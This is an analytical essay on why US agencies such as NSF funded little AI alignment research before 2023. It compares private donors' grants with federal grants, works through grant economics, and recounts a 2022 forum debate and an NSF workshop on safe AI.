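Paul Christiano proposed to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if asked. Owain Evans wanted to infer people's preferences from their behaviour even when they procrastinate or plan badly. Benja Fallenstein planned to build simplified models of the problem of aligning powerful systems. Vincent Conitzer's project is harder to classify. He wanted to build AI that makes plausible moral judgments. This ability might help a very capable system act well, but does not by itself make the system pursue its designers' goals.

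The reliability projects were closer to what NSF and DARPA already funded. Alex Aiken proposed to generate software with proofs that it reasons correctly about probabilities. Stefano Ermon wanted to guarantee the accuracy of similar reasoning, and Thomas Dietterich wanted systems that recognise unfamiliar situations and ask people for help.

If three in ten held for all 37 winners, about 11 did alignment research in the narrow sense. Because the sample had only ten projects, the true number could be between about 4 and 22. The same proportion of the 300 applicants would be 90 alignment proposals. The real figure was probably lower, because the call favored such proposals by giving priority to work relevant to very advanced AI. If alignment proposals were twice as likely to succeed as the others, about 50 people or teams submitted one.

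Judging by these numbers, there was a fair supply of alignment proposals, but much of it may have come from people already in the field. The three proposals in the sample that were clearly about alignment came from Christiano, a doctoral student; Evans, a researcher at FHI; and Fallenstein, a MIRI employee. The established professors in the sample mostly proposed work on reliability. A government call on the same terms might have drawn many eligible applicants and still funded little alignment research, unless it set money aside for it.

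Russell was an important exception, and the other professors' proposals were not just their usual work relabelled. Dietterich said the grant would start research on situations designers had not anticipated at all, in contrast to decades of work on known uncertainties. Francesca Rossi, then president of a major international AI conference, said the programme "fills a gap" in international research funding. GiveWell thought some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, but it was far from clear that most would have. Some professors were evidently ready to move their research closer to alignment if a funder invited them.

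### Whether missing grants kept researchers out of universities

Researchers' jobs may have limited government funding for alignment, but low funding may also have affected which jobs they took. A young academic who cannot win grants on a subject has trouble paying students, publishing and keeping a post, so people who care about the subject leave academia or work on something else. If that happened in alignment, the lack of eligible applicants was partly a result of agencies not funding the subject earlier.

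FHI's early years fit this account. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer subjects that have prestige, a track record and a clear target and that fit within one discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. It could win a grant to study human enhancement, and staff did work they considered less relevant to their goals because it brought in money. Outside faculty members on appointment panels also expected candidates to do work that other academics would understand, so a researcher who wanted to concentrate on alignment had fewer ways to get such a post.

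But MIRI's founders had reasons for staying outside universities. In *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a LessWrong discussion from about 2011, a participant proposed paying for 100 good papers to persuade AI researchers to take safety seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that persuading academics would gain only a little time, because a researcher who worried about the danger would still not know how to build a safe system. He preferred to assemble a team that would solve the underlying problems. Another commenter objected that universities held far more clever people than MIRI would ever employ, with "a huge network in place to give them money". Academic funding had therefore been raised as an option, and MIRI's leading researcher gave it low priority.

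By 2022 the community disagreed about relying on independent work. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that early researchers had worked independently because they thought academia was not ready to create the field, and that it was time to make alignment a respected academic subject. The post called for more peer-reviewed papers and better-defined problems. Both would also have made grant applications easier to write.

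A commenter named Steven replied that some people were in a terrible position to work in academia because they lacked the credentials, and that some projects did not suit it. He agreed that it would be good to have research problems that NSF reviewers could readily understand, but said "you can't just wish that into existence". He thought the field lacked agreed problems because nobody had found the right ones yet. If he was right, even a sympathetic reviewer would have found the proposals hard to judge, so neither the researchers' preferences nor the agencies' prejudices fully explain the shortage of academic posts.

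The lack of grants could also have had only a limited effect between 2015 and 2022, because students take years to become professors who can apply for them. Suppose ten professors had each won a grant in 2015 that paid to train two students, and one student in ten later became a professor. The field would have gained two more eligible applicants, most likely after 2020. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, was a doctoral student at Stanford when he won a small education grant in the 2015 competition, and by 2022 Steven could name him as a professor whose project a donor might fund.

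Grants could have enlarged the pool of eligible applicants much faster by attracting people who were already professors. Dietterich, Ermon and Conitzer could already apply to NSF from their existing posts, and they sent proposals to the competition within months. The agencies had no dedicated call for alignment research, and this probably limited the number of eligible applicants more by leaving established academics on other subjects than by keeping existing alignment researchers out of faculty jobs.

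## Whether private money made government grants unnecessary

Private money could have kept researchers from seeking government grants mainly between about 2019 and 2022, when donors had more money than promising projects to fund. Before then, the field was short of money and still won few government grants. Even between 2019 and 2022, private money was much more attractive than a government grant for independent researchers, but only somewhat more attractive for professors, unless they expected the government agency to reject alignment proposals.

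### Private funding from 2014 to 2022

In 2014 MIRI and FHI did almost all the work on AI safety and spent $1.75 million between them, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Spending roughly doubled in each of the next two years, and by 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

| Year | Private spending on AI safety | What changed |
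|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | Two organisations do nearly all the work |
| 2015 | $3.3m | MIRI grows, and some company researchers join in |
| 2016 | $6.6m | Winners of the 2015 competition start spending |
| 2017 | about $9m | Company teams and new university centres grow |
| 2019 | about $40m | The Survival and Flourishing Fund starts making grants |
| 2020 | $10–50m | MIRI receives its largest Open Philanthropy grant |
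| 2022 | $85–117m | The FTX Future Fund opens in February and collapses in November |

The early figures include companies' safety teams and count money when organisations spent it, while the 2022 figure leaves companies out and counts grants when funders made them. Even so, these differences are far too small to explain growth of about fiftyfold in eight years.

Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, and rising cryptocurrency prices led to several gifts to MIRI in 2017. The Future of Life Institute announced a second round of grants in early 2017. Academic grants from its first round were due to end in 2018, and AI Impacts warned of a possible "funding cliff".

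Donors' attitudes toward MIRI changed quickly. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. A year later, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the foundation awarded $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had praised one of MIRI's results. It added $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. In 2021 two cryptocurrency donors gave MIRI $4 million and $15.6 million.

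The newer funds served different applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund usually ran two rounds a year, and its median AI safety grant was $216,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants could cover individuals' living costs. The FTX Future Fund's first open call ran for three weeks, closed on 21 March 2022, and received more than 1,700 applications. The fund also gave over 100 people budgets to recommend grants from, and usually decided on their recommendations within 72 hours.

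These funders were not fully independent of one another. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who managed the fund.

### The years of scarcity

Plentiful private money cannot explain the lack of government grants in years when private money was scarce. *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (2016) estimated that the field could have made good use of $10–25 million in 2016, but the field spent only $6.6 million. If researchers avoided public funders only because donors were generous, they should have approached public funders more often when private money was scarce.

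FHI turned to government grants because it lacked donations. MIRI received no government money in 2014 or in about 2021, when its contributions were more than 20 times as large. Since MIRI had far less private money in 2014, something other than generous donors must have kept it from winning public grants that year, whether its own preferences or the agencies'. Two organisations are a small sample, but the difference may be that FHI belonged to a university that was used to handling such grants and MIRI did not.

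### How the terms compared

By 2022 a researcher could choose between quite different kinds of grant. The table's figures for the National Science Foundation (NSF) cover its computing directorate and come from the agency's *Merit Review Process* (2023). The table also uses the terms of Open Philanthropy's call for alignment projects, which closed in January 2022, and the Long-Term Future Fund's results from January 2022 to April 2023.

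| | NSF computing grant | Open Philanthropy call | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Mostly US organisations | Anyone | Individuals and organisations |
| Size | $224,000 a year on average, for about three years | Up to $1m over two years | About $37,000 on average |
| Decision | Within six months for 65% of proposals across NSF | Planned for under three months | Median reply in 29 days |

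Some private funders accepted a larger share of applications than the NSF did, but others were much more selective. NSF's computing directorate funded 24% of proposals in 2021, while the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37% of applications. The FTX open call funded 4% of applications, though the rate was much higher for projects in its main areas of interest. Open Philanthropy's Open Phil AI Fellowship chose four doctoral students from 397 applicants in 2021.

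Private grants came with lighter restrictions than government grants. Open Philanthropy asked for a three-page report every six months, and the Long-Term Future Fund let grantees keep their grants out of its public reports, as 52 did. NSF publishes an abstract of each award, so researchers who wanted to keep a project private had a reason to avoid NSF funding.

Speed mattered less to professors than the table suggests, because even private grants usually took several months to get through university bureaucracies, according to AI Impacts. NSF also had a faster option, EAGER grants, which support early work on untested but potentially transformative ideas and which staff can approve without outside reviewers. Between 2017 and 2021, the computing directorate funded 533 of 734 EAGER proposals (73%). The rate was probably so high because many applicants had discussed their ideas with a programme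 officer first. An alignment researcher at an American university who found a sympathetic officer could therefore have had a better chance of funding than with an ordinary NSF proposal.

#### Overheads

Universities charge for buildings and administration on top of the direct costs of research, and NSF grants cover these indirect costs. Suppose a university adds 50 cents to each dollar of research. Of the average $224,000 a year, about $149,000 then goes to the project and $75,000 to indirect costs. A private donor who allowed only 10 cents on the dollar could fund the same project for $164,000. The university would receive about $60,000 a year less than from NSF, so it would have a reason to push its staff towards federal grants.

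Independent researchers also have overheads, such as health insurance and payroll taxes. Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, thought self-employed people should receive about 20–40% more than employees to cover such costs.

### What an hour of applying was worth

The expected return on an application can be worked out with a simple formula:

return per hour = average grant × chance of success ÷ hours spent applying

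The average NSF computing grant pays $224,000 a year for 3.1 years, or about $694,000 in total. With a 24% chance of success, a proposal is worth about $167,000 on average. In a survey of astronomers and psychologists, *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) found that the average proposal took 171 hours, including co-investigators' time. At that rate, the return is about $970 per hour spent on a proposal.

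Funders rarely measure how long private applications take, but a break-even time can be calculated. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million on roughly 870 applications, or $13,900 per application, so applying there returned more per hour than applying to NSF only if an application took less than about 14 hours.

| Private programme | Money paid per application | Hours at which it matches NSF |
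|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022 to early 2023 | $13,900 | 14 |
| FTX open call, 2022 | $16,000 | 16 |
| Open Philanthropy fellowship, 2021 | $2,500 | under 3 |

Someone with a clear idea could plausibly fill in a short form in a day or two, so the first two programmes probably paid more per hour spent applying than NSF did, but not many times more. Open Philanthropy's call for alignment projects was more attractive, with grants averaging about $600,000. If one applicant in five succeeded and each spent 40 hours applying, the expected return was $3,000 an hour, three times NSF's. If only one in ten succeeded, it was $1,500.

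The number of hours is the weakest part of the NSF estimate. In *How long does it take to write a research grant application*, Hill wrote that 171 hours seemed high, noting that the survey covered only 195 people in two disciplines and that a 2006 British estimate was 12 days. At eight hours a day, 12 days would raise the NSF return to about $1,740 an hour. Applicants to Australia's medical research council reported 34 working days per proposal, which would lower the return to about $610 an hour.

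The chance of success matters even more. Across NSF in 2021, 30% of proposals succeeded when the investigator had held an NSF grant before, compared with 20% for other investigators. A newcomer who assumed a 20% chance would still expect about $810 in funding per hour spent applying. A newcomer who thought reviewers would dislike alignment and assumed a 5% chance would expect only $200 per hour. Applying to the Long-Term Future Fund would then be the better choice even if the application took 68 hours.

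Researchers who already thought NSF was unreceptive were therefore the most likely to skip applying because private money was available. The forum commenter who cited the surplus in January 2022 as a reason not to pursue NSF money also warned that NSF might refuse.

Dollars per hour also doesn't show what the money could be spent on. NSF computing grants included an average of half a month's pay a year for the lead researchers and mostly supported students and other costs, so they were of little use to someone who needed a full salary. Two alignment researchers got money from the Long-Term Future Fund without needing to recruit students or plan a three-year project. The fund gave Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical approach to alignment, $100,000 to cover half her income for two years, with MIRI paying the rest. It gave Alexander Turner a series of grants from 2019 onwards and then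 $220,000 for a year's full-time work.

### Who received Open Philanthropy's money in 2022

If private money mostly reached people who could not apply to NSF, it took few applicants away from the agency. The alignment call is a useful test of this because anyone could apply. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* reported a total of $14.5 million in April 2022 and listed 24 recipients.

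| Affiliation | Recipients |
|---|---|
| US university | 17 |
| Canadian university | 2 |
| US research nonprofit | 1 |
| None given | 4 |

Eighteen of the 24 people had an employer that could have submitted a proposal to NSF. They included established professors such as David Blei at Columbia and Dan Klein at Berkeley. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had raised the total to $15.7 million and revised the list, which no longer included the four people without an institution. Twenty of the 23 people then listed worked for American universities or nonprofits.

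Private money had thus reached many more established academics than there were in the small dedicated field. The call was openly about alignment, but an ordinary machine learning reviewer could understand its main research directions, which were measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability and honesty. Recipients could probably have presented much of this work to the NSF as trustworthy AI research.

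If all 18 eligible recipients of private money had instead sent the same projects to NSF, they would have won about four grants at the directorate's 24% success rate. Those grants would have been worth $3 million in total, or roughly $1 million a year, which would have doubled the cautious estimate of government spending on alignment but still been small compared with private funding. Private money probably displaced less government funding than this, because some of these professors took up alignment projects only when Open Philanthropy offered to pay for them.

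### Why professors kept applying for federal grants

University researchers have reasons to seek federal money even when they have a private grant. LSE's *The grant economy as tragedy of the commons* (2015) describes academics who write more and more applications, partly because their employers demand it and partly because everyone else does. The overhead example shows why employers might demand this.

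Open Philanthropy's grants lasted up to two years and were not renewable, though grantees who did outstanding work might be invited to apply for more. A doctorate usually takes longer, so a professor who hired a student on such a grant had to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

These pressures make it unlikely that private grants led many professors to stop applying to NSF. But the grants could still have kept alignment out of professors' NSF proposals. A professor with one project on honest AI and another on faster training could send the first to Open Philanthropy and the second to NSF, leaving the government no alignment project from that professor to fund.

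Professors also stop applying for reasons unrelated to private money. One academic surveyed by von Hippel and von Hippel had applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF) four years in a row, heard that funds were tight, and "finally just gave up". Their analysis suggested that success rates below about 20% would drive at least half of active researchers away from federal funding. In 2021, the NSF declined nearly 1,500 proposals that reviewers had rated at least as highly as the average funded proposal. Some alignment researchers might therefore have stopped applying even without rich donors.

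### Whether private grants help to win public ones

A private grant can also strengthen a later government application by paying for early results or a first paper. *Science Philanthropy’s Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, says that philanthropy lets scientists take risks on early exploratory research. It cites the BRAIN Initiative in neuroscience as a case where public and private money worked well together.

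A track record seems to matter a lot to federal funders. Among 50 researchers in the von Hippels' survey who applied in 2012 and knew the result, 17 of the 35 with recent federal grants succeeded, compared with 1 of the 15 without. The second group is so small that its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The survey also does not establish that a private grant would have had the same effect, because it measured earlier federal success and because researchers who do better work tend to win both times.

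In alignment, private grants sometimes led to more private grants. David Bau of Northeastern University received a grant in the April 2022 round, and Open Philanthropy later gave his university another $562,128 for his research on interpreting language models. His stronger record might also have helped him get NSF funding, but the second private grant made NSF funding less necessary.

Research on other sciences offers only indirect evidence. *Money for Something* (Funk, Glennon and colleagues, 2019), a study of research groups that combine government and private funding, reports that in 2017 the US government spent over $40 billion on university research and private sources spent another $16 billion. NBER's *Are Federal and Private Research Funding Substitutes?* describes data on more than 235,000 people at 22 universities, where the federal government provided 82% of research funding. Private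 money evidently coexists with large public programmes in most of science. Alignment was unusual because donors paid for nearly all of it.

Gannaway, Heutel and Price (2023) tested for crowding out more directly by examining every private donation to a large public university from 1938 to 2012. NSF research grants increased the number of donations but reduced their average size. Either the grants attracted some donors while leading others to give less, or they attracted people who gave small amounts. However, the study examined how public grants affect donors, whereas the dispute about alignment is over how donors affect applications for public grants. Alumni who give to their old university also have little in common with a foundation that pays for particular research projects.

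### From surplus to shortage

The surplus ended soon after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of that year because less money was available. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the fund would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 under the new standards. By July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending. It had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still met its standards, and it hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

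Applications to the fund had also grown, from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Some other funders were giving more than before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, gave about $13 million to AI safety organisations in its first round of 2023, compared with $7 million in all of 2022. The shortage therefore came from a rapid rise in applications as well as the loss of FTX.

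In July 2023 the LessWrong post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that grantmakers who used to have money left over could no longer fund all the promising applications. The post dated the change to the previous month or two, while some commenters thought it had begun months earlier, with FTX's collapse. Staff at two research organisations replied that they needed money. Another commenter had heard from people at Open Philanthropy that their main problem was too few qualified staff to assess grants. The result for applicants was much the same, since good projects still had to wait.

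If researchers had ignored government funding mainly because donations were plentiful, the shortage should have made them more interested in it. The early response was weak. One commenter on the post asked about public funding and said that people who talked to politicians were calling for regulation more than for research money. But eight months was a short time to judge the response, because an NSF application could take longer than that from start to finish.

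Another commenter pointed out that professors could get grants closed to independent researchers, and suggested that the two groups work together. Someone replied that most professors probably had no time to mentor anyone else. Many people who had lived on small private grants would have needed an eligible employer before they could apply to NSF, and the employers best placed to hire them were already full.

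## Whether distrust of government kept researchers away

Some alignment researchers openly opposed government involvement in their field, but there is hardly any evidence that this opposition led them to turn down public money. The fullest record of their views is the January 2022 forum debate over the joint response to NSF.

### The campaign for an NSF topic

NSF's Convergence Accelerator funded work to turn basic research into things people could use. Each year NSF picked at least two topics, and teams drawn from universities, companies, nonprofits and government competed for grants on each. To find topics, NSF put out a request for information, and anyone could respond with an idea. NSF discussed up to 12 of the ideas with the people who had sent them, then paid for workshops to develop the promising ones. Winning teams built an early prototype in the first phase, and some went on to a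 second phase worth up to $5 million over two years, according to a presentation by NSF (2022).

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose research on disinformation the programme had funded, raised the opportunity on an email list about AI safety. On 20 January 2022 Evan R. Murphy published her message in *Action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, having also posted it on LessWrong. Murphy asked readers to sign up for a few small tasks before NSF's deadline on 28 February.

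The plan copied the earlier joint response on disinformation, which Dori-Hacohen credited with bringing in $9 million. NSF called that topic Trust and Authenticity in Communications Systems and funded 12 teams in the first phase. The $9 million equals $750,000 per team, so it may cover only the first phase, with larger grants to follow. Her claim that the response brought in the money is harder to check, because NSF described the topic as complementing wider federal efforts against misinformation and might have chosen it without any campaign.

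She wanted several people to send in "distinct but related proposals". She expected some benefit even if NSF rejected the topic, because the programme managers who read the responses might come to see AI safety as important and fund it elsewhere.

The request is a good test of distrust because a researcher who wanted NSF involved in the field could say so with very little effort. Respondents did not need a position that made them eligible for a grant, and NSF asked only for short answers about the need the topic would meet, the disciplines and organisations involved, and some results achievable in three years.

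### The objections

The highest-scoring reply came from Larks, the commenter who had counted the private funders. Larks doubted that NSF's money would go to the right problem, because reviewers with prestigious qualifications might not understand it and many of the best safety researchers would stay with private funders to avoid the slow, uncertain process. The grants would then go largely to academics in related fields who presented their existing work as safety, "thereby diluting the field". Larks compared the likely result to AI ethics.

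Larks accepted that NSF money could make the field more prestigious, but thought the sums were too small to matter. The programme had only $12.5 million, and Larks could not imagine NSF spending even 2% of its budget ($170 million) on AI safety in 2023. Larks also thought that if researchers somehow had $170 million worth of good proposals, private donors would pay for them anyway.

Oliver Habryka explained his opposition in what he called a very rough outline. Private money was already abundant, and he had four further reasons for expecting NSF to do net harm:

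- People he knew at several organisations had accepted government grants. He thought they had regretted it every time, because the money distorted their research.
- Funders like NSF had derailed whole fields by changing researchers' incentives. His main example was nanotechnology.
- NSF's arrival would attract hostile people who would distract and disrupt the field.
- Prestigious research on the dangers of very advanced AI might make a race to build it more likely.

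He said he was still quite confused about the danger of a race, but he found it plausible that the publication of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, had been quite bad for the world.

Murphy quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning from a discussion published two months earlier. Yudkowsky had imagined national security officials convincing their foreign counterparts that stealing and running the code of a very advanced AI would be as bad as a full nuclear launch. He could see how he would attempt this but was not sure it was possible, and he asked people to talk to him first because such attempts could easily backfire. The passage is about diplomacy and secrecy, not research grants. Murphy accepted the concern in general but thought it did not apply to the NSF campaign, which was unlikely to directly affect policy or regulation.

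### The replies, and how opinion divided

Murphy argued that the additional good research would be worth some wasted money, and that the surplus of private funding might not last until 2023. Habryka thought funding was unlikely to change over the next few years. Murphy turned out to be right about private funding when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

To prevent relabelled work, Murphy suggested asking NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Murphy thought that most alignment researchers considered it useful, and that concrete experiments made projects less likely to drift. This might have satisfied Larks, but it would have been harder to persuade NSF, which wanted topics that drew on many disciplines and met a pressing social need.

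Others disagreed about universities. One participant argued that the community exaggerated academia's perverse incentives and undervalued having many more intelligent people work on the problem. Another replied that academics might settle on the wrong framing of the problem and be slow to give it up. This person put the chance of something similar happening at 6% or more.

About a day after posting, Murphy judged that many people on the two forums supported the campaign and that some definitely had concerns. A few were so sceptical of academic research that Murphy doubted any response to NSF could satisfy them. Many more concerns were about vague grants that would be labelled AI safety without contributing to it.

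The votes on the Effective Altruism Forum were also mixed. Murphy's post had a score of 20, Larks's main objection 27 and Habryka's two comments 15 and 5, while none of Murphy's replies scored above 6. These are net scores, and some users' votes count more than others', so they do not show how many people voted each way. A reader could also have voted for both the campaign and an objection to it.

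### Different kinds of distrust

The critics had several fears, which would affect a researcher's behaviour in different ways.

| Fear | What someone acting on it would do |
|---|---|
| A race to build advanced AI | Publish less and avoid officials' attention |
| Pressure on one's own research | Turn down public grants |
| Other people's relabelled work | Oppose a new public programme |
| Bad incentives in academia | Stay out of universities |

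Fear of an AI race gives researchers little reason to prefer private money to government money. Prestigious work on the dangers of AI could attract the same attention if a donor paid for it, and Habryka's example was a book, not a government project. Researchers who wanted to keep their results quiet did have a reason to prefer private money, because NSF publishes abstracts of the projects it funds.

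Someone who worries about relabelled work has reason to oppose a new programme, but also to apply once the programme exists. *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants* later invited eligible researchers to seek money for themselves and to help "raise the sanity waterline of government grant-makers". A researcher could therefore have agreed with everything Larks wrote in January 2022 and still sent NSF a proposal a year later.

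Contempt for academic incentives affects people earlier, when they choose their jobs. In the harsh version of this view, one participant said, academia eventually drives out almost everyone who tries to do responsible, valuable work. In the mild version, academia wastes a lot of money and effort, but competent people can still do good research there. The participant held the mild view and worried more about actively harmful projects, such as federally funded gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

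Someone who held the harsh view would probably never take a faculty post, so the record would show them as ineligible for many grants rather than unwilling to apply. Yudkowsky is close to this case, since in about 2011 he preferred building his own team to persuading academics. Distrust may therefore explain part of the shortage of eligible researchers, even if few people who could apply refused to.

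### What NSF decided

AI safety did better in the programme than the critics might have expected. NSF funded 11 of the ideas as workshops, including one on "provably safe and beneficial" AI. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) held it at Berkeley from 7 to 9 October 2022. NSF paid $93,856 for the workshop and described the proposal as a strong one on a subject with a lot of potential that researchers had "very sparsely visited so far".

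The workshop dealt openly with very advanced AI. Russell gave a talk on keeping AI systems safe as they become far more capable. Participants were invited to discuss whether transparent, well-understood components could produce artificial general intelligence, and how to secure the world's computers so that unsafe AI could not run on them. According to CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, NSF would use the workshop's report to decide whether to fund a grant programme of up to $40 million over three years.

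NSF was to consider that report alongside one from a sister workshop on the ethical design of AI. Raschid's *C-Accel Track Recommendation* proposed a 2023 topic on ethical design, with practical results such as audit methods and checklists for companies. The participants had focused on near-term benefits and left aside "far-future concerns, e.g., superintelligence". If NSF had combined the two proposals, much of the money could have gone to trustworthy AI research, as Larks feared.

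Forty million dollars over three years is about $13 million a year. That is 11–16% of what private donors gave to AI safety in 2022, which lends some support to Habryka's view that NSF could not add much in proportion. But it is also about 13 times the cautious estimate of yearly government spending on alignment, so a quarter of it would have more than tripled that spending.

In 2023 NSF chose three other topics: equitable water supplies, chemical sensors and designs inspired by nature. Its announcement does not give how many responses the request received, so it is unclear how selective the first stage was or how many responses came from Murphy's campaign. The award record for the Berkeley workshop does not mention the campaign, and Russell's group may have suggested the topic independently.

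#### What the refusal shows

The refusal is weak evidence that NSF disliked alignment. NSF named five of the 11 workshops as sources for the three winning topics. If it had picked five at random, it would have left out both AI workshops 27% of the time (6/11 × 5/10).

NSF also did not choose two topics backed by other organised groups. The American Geophysical Union's *Encouraging NSF funding for Community Science* reports that more than 200 people took part in a workshop on community science and resilience. *Building Resilience to Climate Driven Extreme Events with Computing Innovations* (Hunter, 2022) describes a two-part workshop that the Computing Community Consortium held for the same programme.

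The programme's criteria also favoured some subjects over others. NSF wanted examples of results that would benefit society within three years, and gave low priority to topics it had already covered, including AI's effect on jobs and data sharing for AI. A team could plausibly build a better water filter or a portable sensor in three years, but it would have been much harder to promise a way of controlling AI systems that did not exist yet. NSF announced a separate $20 million call for AI safety research in February 2023, so it was evidently willing to fund the subject through another programme.

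The refusal also does not show that distrust made the campaign fail. NSF's questionnaire collected ideas for topics, so sceptics could withhold their support but could not vote against AI safety. A safety topic survived the early stages, where a lack of responses would have done the most damage. Attendance at the workshop was not a problem either, since the organisers had planned for 50 people and 51 came (Russell 2023, *Progress Report*).

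### Whether anyone refused public money

Nobody in the forum debate mentioned turning down a government grant, or choosing not to apply for one, because of distrust. Larks predicted that many good researchers would prefer private funding, but mainly because it was quicker and more certain.

Habryka's evidence concerns people who accepted government money and regretted it. Distrust had not kept them away the first time, and at least one agency had been willing to fund them. Some of the grants may have been for other subjects, since Habryka was describing people across effective altruism as well as alignment. Regret could have kept them from applying again, and their stories could have discouraged colleagues. But Habryka did not name them or say how many there were, and people who were happy with their grants had less reason to mention them.

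Misgivings did not always lead researchers to refuse government money. Bostrom accepted a European Research Council grant in 2015, although his institute had earlier complained about chasing academic money. Some alignment organisations also asked the US government in 2016 to fund alignment research.

Russell's centre is a less clear case. It relied on donations, and six years after it opened, Russell called the Berkeley event its "first government-funded workshop". The centre may have been reluctant to take government money earlier, but it may also have had enough private money, or no agency may have offered to pay for such an event. Russell did accept NSF money for a workshop on the subject that Habryka wanted NSF to stay out of.

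There are no known refusals, but some may have gone unrecorded, since people who decide never to apply leave no record. It was also easier for researchers who distrusted government to avoid its money during the surplus of private funding than in 2015, when the same researchers might have been less particular about who funded them.

Distrust would have had to be very common to explain much of the shortfall. If a fifth of eligible researchers refused to apply, and they were otherwise similar to their colleagues, the number of government grants would fall by a fifth. Nine in ten would have had to refuse for the number to fall to a tenth. The support for Murphy's campaign makes that unlikely, although the forums' readers were not a representative sample of eligible researchers.

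### Private spending on work with government

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, was willing to pay for closer contact with government. In 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises policymakers on AI and national security. That was more than the most NSF might have spent on a safe AI topic. Funding CSET also meant drawing security officials' attention to advanced AI, which someone worried about an AI race might have wanted to avoid.

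The grant does not show that Open Philanthropy wanted government to fund alignment research. CSET mostly studied policy, and a donor could reasonably want officials to understand AI but not to choose research projects.

Researchers funded by donations also dealt directly with governments. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Russell's centre advised on draft AI regulations in the European Union and the United States. In January 2023, Russell took part in a British Foreign Office consultation on existential risk from AI, the risk that it causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. By then ChatGPT had made AI a much bigger political subject, so these contacts only roughly indicate how researchers behaved earlier.

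Open Philanthropy's part in NSF's 2023 call is better evidence about research funding. The foundation paid for some of the $20 million. The forum announcement, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, described the foundation's support as essential and said that the call had taken a year to negotiate. The talks must therefore have begun at about the time of the forum debate, so other people in the field were working with NSF to bring it in while Habryka was arguing that it should stay out.

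NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's own foundation) from taking part in any proposal for the grants, even as unfunded collaborators.

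## Whether the agencies were unreceptive

US officials heard the case for alignment research in 2016 and wrote part of it into the national research plan. But no agency gave alignment its own call for proposals or its own budget before 2023. This is good evidence that the agencies gave the subject low priority, but weaker evidence that they would have refused good proposals, because there is almost no record of alignment researchers sending them any.

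### What researchers asked for in 2016

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, issued a request for information on AI. Its questions covered safety and control, gaps in research, and how the federal government could encourage work across disciplines. Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the officials in charge, reported 161 responses from individuals, academics, nonprofits and companies. A few respondents sent more than one. X, the research lab that grew out of Google, submitted nearly the same text twice.

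The responses that OSTP published include five from people at organisations working on alignment. Three of the five explicitly asked for public money.

| Respondent | What they wanted | Request for public money |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | At least 5% of AI funding for robustness, interpretability, value alignment and safety | Yes, with a figure |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Federal funding for technical safety research | Yes |
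| Ian Goodfellow, for OpenAI | Public funding for research on AI that learns its users' values | Yes, in one sentence |
| Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher | Support for conferences led by researchers such as Stuart Russell | Implied |
| MIRI's main submission | Encouragement of research on safety and control | No |

The Future of Life Institute's request for 5% of government AI research funding was ambitious. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, so 5% would have been $55 million a year, about eight times what private sources spent on AI safety in 2016. But the institute defined the qualifying research so broadly that an agency could meet the target without funding alignment. The Federation of American Scientists later estimated that NSF's computing directorate gave about 8% of its AI money to robustness and interpretability.

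FHI's request for government funding was the most practical. Nick Bostrom listed four research topics that he called "shovel ready", including how to stop a learning system from resisting human interruption and how to infer people's preferences when they behave irrationally. He named six experts who might help officials navigate the field, and suggested that officials ask Open Philanthropy about its experience of funding such work at American universities. He also called regulation premature.

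Goodfellow spent more of his response on nearer-term problems, such as inputs altered to fool AI systems. He asked the government to fund defences against such inputs, and DARPA began funding this work in 2019 through its GARD program. His request on alignment was much vaguer. He wrote that researchers were starting to look at the problem and that public funding could help them address it early.

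MIRI described the technical problems in more detail than the others, listed many research directions, and recommended that policymakers encourage work on them. It did not ask the government to fund any of this work, although OSTP had practically invited such requests in one of its questions. DeepMind's response dealt with data security, fairness, transparency and autonomous weapons. It did not raise alignment, even though Bostrom had named two of the company's founders among the experts who shared his long-term concerns.

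The consultation therefore counts against the idea that the field as a whole shunned government money. But the 161 responses contained only three clear requests for funding that mentioned alignment, and only one of those gave an amount.

### The government's answer

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, gave the official reply in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016). NSF and the Department of Defense both had representatives on the subcommittee that developed the report.

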